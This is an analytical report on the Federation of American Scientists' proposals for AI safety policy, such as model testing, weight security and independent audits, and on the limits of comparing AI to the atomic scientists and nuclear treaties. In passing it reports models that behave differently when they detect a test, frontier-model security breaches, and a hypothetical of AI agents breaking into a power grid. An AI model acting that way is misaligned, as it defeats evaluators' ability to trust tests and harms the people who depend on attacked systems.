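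The first pillar is testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Testers verify that a system meets its specification and validate that it suits its real purpose. Current methods of validation are weak. A high score on the law school admission test does not show that a model can practise law, and correct answers to virology questions do not show that it can help someone do harmful work in a laboratory. Models may also solve one problem and fail on a similar one, and some behave differently when they detect a test. FAS wants evaluators to start from a specific route to harm, find the steps that currently stop attackers, and measure how much AI helps with those steps.

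The same pillar includes an early-warning system in which officials would track chip production, data centre construction, the use of AI in different industries and the share of AI research done by AI. Automated research matters most because it could speed up progress and leave governments less time to act. FAS also wants thresholds based on particular abilities, such as working alone for long periods, because people define AGI and "superintelligence" in conflicting ways. The administration has since made the vocabulary looser. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

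FAS leaves a large gap in this plan. It warns of "dashboard theater", in which officials collect indicators and do nothing with them, but it says the question of which indicators should trigger action is still open. Without agreed triggers, officials could watch every indicator rise and still argue about whether to respond.

The second pillar covers the models themselves, above all their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it and strip out its safeguards. FAS wants security requirements to tighten as models become more capable, and it wants developers to produce written safety plans. It treats state laws in California and New York as useful evidence about such plans, but not as finished templates for a federal law. It concedes that technical controls are brittle, since developers who release their weights openly can spread similar abilities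 without those controls.

The third pillar covers high-risk uses, such as military decisions, cyber operations and the design of biological materials. FAS asks for independent evaluation, continuous monitoring, logs of what systems did and tested fallback procedures. It also wants rules to address whether the person supervising a system has the time, information, authority and training to overrule it, because someone without these can only approve what the system proposes.

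This part of the plan draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact unexpectedly and too fast for operators to step in. Other scholars have answered that aircraft carriers and air traffic control stay safe because their staff constantly look for small failures. FAS accepts parts of both views but doubts that companies racing one another can maintain such vigilance. It therefore advises against building AI into tightly connected systems without a strong reason.

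The remaining pillars are helping defenders and preparing for failure. Developers would give hospitals, utilities and other vetted defenders early access to models that can find software flaws, so they could fix their systems before attackers had the same tools. FAS acknowledges that giving only vetted defenders early access would delay some beneficial uses. Governments would strengthen public health and basic cybersecurity, rehearse the worst cases, and plan how to shut down an AI system that had escaped control.

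### The proposals in detail

The most detailed plans appear in separate memos, many of them by outside specialists working through the Day One Project or FAS's fellowships. In *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* (June 2025), Joe O'Brien, then a fellow, proposed enlarging the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models and developing standards. CAISI then had $10 million a year. O'Brien proposed raising that to between $67 million and $155 million, plus $155 million to $275 million for setup.

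Most of the new powers in O'Brien's plan concern emergencies. The director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks, and could put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing and convene urgent meetings of national security officials. The centre would also need its own secure computers, because some tests require direct access to a model's weights, and storing the weights badly would make them easier to steal. O'Brien thought that 128 to 512 advanced chips might be enough, far fewer than companies use for training, but that they would need protection against foreign intelligence services.

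In February 2026 David Jacobs and Oliver Stephenson, who helps run FAS's AI policy work, proposed a separate institution in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. It would be a federally funded research and development centre, which an outside organisation runs for a government department, as the California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The main advantage is that it could pay more than the government does. By their account, AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the usual federal maximum, and senior researchers earn five times that maximum or more. A prototype would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full laboratory, they point to an existing centre with about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million.

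Jacobs and Stephenson want much of the same testing as O'Brien, but they argue for it differently. O'Brien wrote about loss of human control and weapons of mass destruction. Jacobs and Stephenson wrote mostly about exports, international standards and competition with other countries, and tied their laboratory to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. This probably made the administration more receptive. But a laboratory that Congress funds to promote American AI abroad may find it awkward to report that an American model is dangerous.

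*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published on 28 September 2026, addresses a different conflict of interest. AI companies now test their own models or choose the firms that do. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh want a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to companies, so that developers could no longer pick their own. Companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the system. This would go further than financial auditing, one of the systems the proposal draws on, in which companies still choose among approved firms.

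Garcia and Siegel Singh overstate the problem when they write that safety claims rest "entirely" on companies' own tests and chosen vendors. CAISI already evaluates models, and O'Brien praised its work. The larger weakness is that joining Garcia and Siegel Singh's plan would be voluntary, so a company with something to hide could stay out. Others had also argued for independent checks before them. Fortune (2026) reported in January that OpenAI's former policy chief had founded an institute to call for independent audits. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, which Garcia and Siegel Singh cite, Fathom describes a similar voluntary scheme, with licensed verifiers and greater legal clarity for companies that join.

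FAS also works on everyday uses of AI. In *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* (2026), Jon Peha considers software that drafts police reports. Some vendors say it cuts writing time by 80 to 90 per cent, but an error in a report could lead to charges against an innocent person. The United States has more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies, and most cannot test such products themselves. Peha wants the Justice Department's research institute to evaluate the tools and publish its findings. Each agency would then write its own policy on training, transparency and whether to use the tools at all. This would spare small departments the cost of testing, but Peha does not ask for binding national rules, so a department could still ignore the results.

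More proposals are on the way. In October 2026 FAS announced a new group of AI safety policy fellows. More than 3,700 people had applied to its fellowship programme. The fellows will work on how the government evaluates frontier models before using them, on biosecurity and on training people for AI safety jobs. O'Brien's fellowship was part-time and lasted six months, which was enough time to write a detailed memo but probably not to get its proposals through Congress.

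### Has the government followed FAS's advice?

Several government actions resemble FAS's proposals, but the timing rarely suggests that FAS caused them. On 26 February 2026 Senator Todd Young and three colleagues from both parties reintroduced a bill, *To establish artificial intelligence standards, metrics, and evaluation tools* (2026), which FAS cites as an effort to give CAISI a basis in law. O'Brien had noted in 2025 that bills to do this were already before both chambers.

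According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the AI Action Plan gave many tasks to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body. The White House released the plan on 23 July 2025, about a month after O'Brien's memo, so the memo had little time to shape it. But the plan clearly influenced FAS, since Jacobs and Stephenson designed their laboratory around it.

Two newer programmes resemble FAS's ideas but differ in purpose or scope. Commerce opened a National AI Center in San Francisco in March 2026, a month after the laboratory memo. But MeriTalk reports that the idea came from a July 2025 order on AI exports, and the centre promotes exports and helps agencies adopt commercial products. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) reports that NIST began offering voluntary tests in July 2026 on data that developers have not seen. The tests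 avoid a common flaw because models cannot have memorised the answers. The first tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, not the dangerous abilities that most concern FAS.

In June 2024, FAS published a memo calling for a national system to report AI failures. Members of the House introduced a bill on the subject that September, but it did not become law. The timing is only weak evidence that the memo had any effect.

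Executive Order 14409 has more practical force. Under it, security agencies develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. If the director of the National Security Agency decides that a model crosses the threshold, the government asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before "trusted partners" receive the model. This resembles the early access for defenders that FAS recommends, but FAS took that idea partly from another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

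In a memo on the order, FAS objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. It also objects that nobody has published the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which could give well-connected firms an unfair advantage. It proposes that federally funded research centres run the tests and NIST publish the criteria, while the NSA keeps the final decision. The testing would cost roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year.

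Other groups want many of the same things, which makes FAS's effect harder to isolate. IFP has argued for a stronger CAISI, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where O'Brien has also published, promotes his memo on its site. FAS does have access to policymakers. It gave six briefings to them and their offices during the FLI project, and in February 2024 it joined a consortium of more than 200 organisations advising CAISI's predecessor, as it announced in *FAS joins US AI Safety Institute Research Consortium* (2024). But access is much weaker evidence of influence than historians have for 1946, when reporters and congressmen described the scientists' pressure as it happened. FAS claims only that its call for a stronger CAISI "aligns with" the Action Plan and the efforts in Congress.

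### FLI's money and the awards

FLI funded *Converging Risks* and helped to organise the workshops, and the report thanks its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, as a partner. FAS cites Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* and an FLI statement on superintelligence among its sources for the "autonomous power" view, so FLI had a stake in one of the positions that FAS was assessing. The report carries a disclaimer that its views "do not necessarily reflect the positions of the funders or participants". It thanks FLI for "generous support" but gives no sum, so its readers cannot judge how much FAS depends on the money.

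FAS seems to have reached its recommendations independently of FLI, which funded the work. FLI's statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. FAS does not endorse a ban and writes that dealing with these risks "does not require halting innovation". It also gives the "normal technology" view, whose supporters tend to doubt FLI's main fears, equal standing with "autonomous power". FLI's money probably influenced the choice of subject more than the recommendations, since FAS might not have spent 18 months on AI and global catastrophe without it.

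The project ended on 20 May 2026 with a gala at the International Spy Museum in Washington. The invitation, *AI & Global Risk Gala* (2026), listed Senator Elissa Slotkin and several House members among the guests. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) announced AI Impact Awards for advocates, civil society entrepreneurs, industry experts and policymakers. *FAS AI Impact Awards Presented to Advocates, Entrepreneurs, Industry Experts, and Policymakers* named Sneha Revanur, founder of the campaign group Encode, for the civil society award.

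In 2023 FAS gave public service awards to Senators Chuck Schumer and Todd Young for their work on the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds research and chip manufacturing (Federation of American Scientists, 2023). Young later sponsored the AI standards bill. There is no sign of a bargain, since the award was for a different law, but an organisation that gives prizes to legislators and wants their votes has a reason to criticise them gently.

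FAS's ties to industry raise a similar concern. The contributors whom FAS and FLI thank include Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. FAS notes that being on the list does not imply endorsement. FAS needs people like Meserole to learn what companies are doing, but it also recommends rules those companies would have to follow.

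## How far does the atomic scientists' example fit AI?

FAS still introduces itself as founded by the people who built the first atomic bombs, and other writers hold up the same scientists as a model for AI. In *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, an essay in The Atlantic, the political scientist John Mark Hansen argues that the makers of a powerful technology have the knowledge and the duty to help society deal with its dangers. AI safety researchers have asked whether such warnings work. Katja Grace studied Leo Szilard's attempt to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed, and found that his success was limited or ambiguous. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works, including hers.

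Campaigners for international control of AI are more interested in the treaties. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* cites the failure of the Baruch Plan as proof that states resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. It also cites the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s as proof that bitter rivals can still agree on limits.

FAS makes a narrower claim. In an August 2026 essay, Angela Kellett of FAS describes AI as changing risks that already exist and writes that it has "supercharged the threat of nuclear weapons". On this view, AI is more an added reason to worry about nuclear weapons than a new danger comparable to them.

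### Where the likeness holds and where it breaks

The atomic scientists knew things that officials did not. Oppenheimer had to teach the State Department's advisers about atomic energy before they could write a plan to control it. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the Baruch Plan written with AI in mind, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude that experts can greatly influence policy if they are politically skilled. The physicists often lacked this skill. The diplomat George Kennan found them politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens", although they forecast the Soviet bomb better than Groves did.

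Like the atomic scientists, AI developers know more about their technology than outsiders do, but they also sell it. An executive who calls a model dangerous may be sincere and may also be advertising its power. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) reports that Anthropic called for slower progress at the frontier in 2026 and that the heads of other AI companies agreed. The Trump administration accused developers of "doomerism". The physicists had an interest of their own, since secrecy hampered their research, but they had no financial stake in the bomb. FAS's founders had also worked on the weapon themselves, whereas its present staff learned much of what they know about frontier AI from guests at their workshops.

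The danger was also easier to see in 1945. The Franck group's warnings had little effect before Hiroshima, but afterwards nobody doubted what the bomb could do. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that the accident risks of AI were "more subtle, theory dependent, or fantastic seeming". That is less true now, after the security breaches by frontier models that came to light from July 2026 onwards, but none of them was comparable to the destruction of a city. The Federation of American Scientists compares a rapid loss of control over AI to computer worms and pandemics instead of the bomb. Worms and viruses both copy themselves and exploit weaknesses in systems that people depend on. The NotPetya worm caused more than $10 billion in damage, and COVID-19 more than $10 trillion. These are better comparisons for software that might spread by itself, though neither a worm nor a virus can plan.

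Several of the works in Hatz's review overstate how united the response to Hiroshima was when they contrast it with today's disputes over AI. Americans in 1945 agreed that the bomb was terrible, but many officials concluded that the United States should keep it, and some called it "the winning weapon". A disaster caused by AI might likewise persuade governments that the technology is powerful without persuading them to share control of it.

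Ownership is a more serious difference. The American government owned the bomb, the plants and the uranium, so Congress could move them all from the army to a civilian commission by passing one law. Private companies own frontier AI, sell it around the world and would continue to develop it whatever a new agency did. Hansen still sees a similarity, because corporate ownership keeps decisions from the public much as military secrecy did. That is a fair argument for public oversight, but oversight would still be harder to achieve than the civilian control the founders sought, because a law on AI must regulate property the government doesn't own.

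The May-Johnson bill also gave the scientists a single target, which helped them win in Congress. A supporter in 1945 could send a telegram asking a congressman to vote against it. AI policy covers police software, chip exports, laboratory biology and much else, and different committees and agencies handle each. But the founders' domestic campaign did some harm to their work for international control, which most of them cared about more. Zaidi and Dafoe quote the historian Barton Bernstein, who found that scientists gave "far more energy and thought in 1946" to civilian control than to studying American plans for international control. The domestic fight also pushed Republicans who sided with the military on the bill towards the military's view of international control.

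Computer chips are the physical counterpart to uranium in this comparison. Advanced chips are tangible and few companies make them, so governments can track them more easily than data or algorithms. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than some nuclear verification if inspectors focus on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. But chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to find, and customers can rent them remotely. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips in November 2026, including chips in overseas data centres.

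Copied model weights are a harder problem. A country that ships a kilogram of uranium abroad no longer has it, but copying a model's weights leaves both parties with the whole model, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Controls on chips can therefore slow the development of the next model but cannot recall one that has already spread. The planners of 1946 admitted that a country with a large plant and skilled engineers could reverse the "denaturing" of reactor fuel. Stripping the safeguards from an openly released model takes much less equipment and skill.

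### Which lessons does the record support?

One common lesson is to prepare a plan before the crisis. Preparation helped in the 1940s by letting people choose what others would argue about, but it did not decide who won. The War Department had a bill ready by October 1945, and the bill still failed. The government had no plan for international control in 1945. In September Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, presented a memorandum so unclear that some of those present thought he wanted to give the bomb to the Soviet Union. A detailed plan came only in March 1946, seven months after Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved international control.

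Access to decision-makers helped less than its advocates suggest. Scientists who had it could help draft proposals, but politicians with other concerns decided what became of them. Niels Bohr met Roosevelt in 1944 to argue for international control and left believing he had made an impression, but he had mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. Oppenheimer got his ideas into an official report, but Truman, who called him a "cry-baby scientist", then gave Baruch the power to change the policy. The younger physicists had no such access to the president, yet they helped defeat a bill that Oppenheimer had endorsed.

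The record more strongly supports acting while public attention lasts. The scientists did best in the few months between Hiroshima and the spy scare of February 1946, and lost ground afterward. But attention did not bring understanding. Much of the public kept believing in a single "atomic secret" that the Soviet Union might steal, although scientists repeatedly explained that the basic physics was already public.

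Allies outside science clearly mattered too, since a thousand laboratory workers could not have had the same reach in Congress on their own. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a campaign may need "realists", people who judge policy by national power. Eisenhower's help with the Vandenberg amendment fits this advice. An AI campaign would ignore one of the better-supported lessons if it enlisted only people who already fear AI.

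### The Baruch Plan and the "normal technology" reply

Zaidi and Dafoe think several obstacles would have defeated the Baruch Plan even with better diplomacy. The plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium and gave the Soviet Union nothing comparable in return at that stage. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviets' only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress, and that the plan asked them to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue. A fairer order of steps would not have solved the deeper problem, which was that real inspection would have opened up Stalin's closed society.

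An AI treaty could face the same problem, since inspectors who can rule out secret training may also learn how a rival builds its models. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little to its security. They see no comparable point at which more capable AI would stop being useful, so rivals have less reason to agree on a limit.

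*The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) infers that a powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. ControlAI wants international agreements that make it politically easier for states to give up power. The history favours partial measures, because governments refused a world authority but later accepted a weaker atomic agency, test limits and arms treaties. But it is a single case, as Zaidi and Dafoe warn, and a different shock might have led to a different outcome.

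People who see AI as a "normal technology", more like electricity than the bomb, think the nuclear comparison misleads in two ways. It draws attention to the invention, when they expect most of the harm and benefit to come from the institutions that use it. It also suggests a sudden emergency that only an extraordinary authority could handle, when in their view most of the work lies in training, procurement and ordinary regulation.

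The objection is strong against proposals for a world monopoly on AI, but weaker against comparisons with nuclear history as a whole, which includes power stations as well as bombs. Some works in Hatz's review draw on reactor safety rules, which require operators to show in advance that they keep risks below set limits, and on special rules about who pays after an accident. Such rules suit a technology that spreads through ordinary industries. Hatz also defends the comparison by arguing that we learn something even from finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is true, but it makes the comparison almost impossible to refute. A better test is whether a particular nuclear policy would work for AI.

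### A hotline for AI incidents

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange secure official messages around the clock, mostly notifications that arms control agreements require. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, both governments announced a similar plan for AI. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House also said that a wider dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

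Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, considers the centres a useful but limited model. If an American company's AI agents broke into the Chinese power grid without anyone intending it, Beijing might take the intrusion for an attack. If the intrusion reached networks that also carried military communications, Chinese leaders might fear for their nuclear forces. A quick message could explain the accident. Fixed message formats would also make the two governments decide beforehand what to report and who should report it.

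The nuclear centres, however, report what governments themselves do, so a government that must give notice of a military activity already knows about it. In the grid example, the company would first have to notice the intrusion and then tell Washington. American rules are light and largely voluntary, and some of the cyber incidents of 2026 came to light only because companies reported them. Al-Sayed concludes that the model is "pointless if not accompanied by state regulation of AI companies". That goes a little too far, because the country under attack could still use the channel to ask what was happening, though Washington might not know.

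The AI channel also lacks a treaty to define what counts as an incident. Two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the United States and China need to make a habit of talking before they face an emergency, a modest version of the lesson about preparation.

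Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope of the pledge is uncertain because Bessent, in remarks carried by AsiaOne, referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". AsiaOne's report does not mention the incident channel. The leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

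### What the founders asked for and what FAS asks for now

| | The founders, 1945–46 | FAS, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the technology | A civilian commission in place of the army | Private companies, with government testing and security requirements |
| Other countries | An international authority over dangerous work | Sharing information about risks between governments |
| Secrecy | As little as possible | Stronger protection for model weights, and trusted channels for companies' sensitive information |
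| Main audience | Voters, who would press Congress | Officials and congressional staff |

*Converging Risks* recommends neither a pause in AI development nor an international authority. The memos by O'Brien, by Jacobs and Stephenson, and by Garcia and Siegel Singh propose American institutions. The report's closest proposal to a pause is to delay broad access to capabilities that favour attackers, which would restrict who can use a model but would not stop a company from building it. The Federation of American Scientists does recognise that geopolitical and commercial competition weakens the incentive to slow deployment.

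There are good reasons for this caution. The founders won a domestic law but failed to get the international authority they wanted, and the present administration opposes even global rules. FAS's proposals would also be useful if an international agreement came later. An incident channel, for example, needs companies that report failures and officials who can understand the reports, and FAS asks for both. The case for a pause, by contrast, is much weaker if progress is slow.

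The strongest reason against it comes from FAS's own account of the "autonomous power" view, which holds that the chance to act before the dangers arrive "may already be closing". If so, better testing could show officials a danger that they had no authority to stop. Zaidi and Dafoe also found that radical proposals can become official policy in the right circumstances, as international control briefly did in 1946. Someone has to make those proposals first, but FLI and ControlAI already do so for AI, so FAS may do more good by building the capacity that any agreement would need. Even so, by the autumn of 2026 the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower progress, which is more than FAS had asked of them in May.
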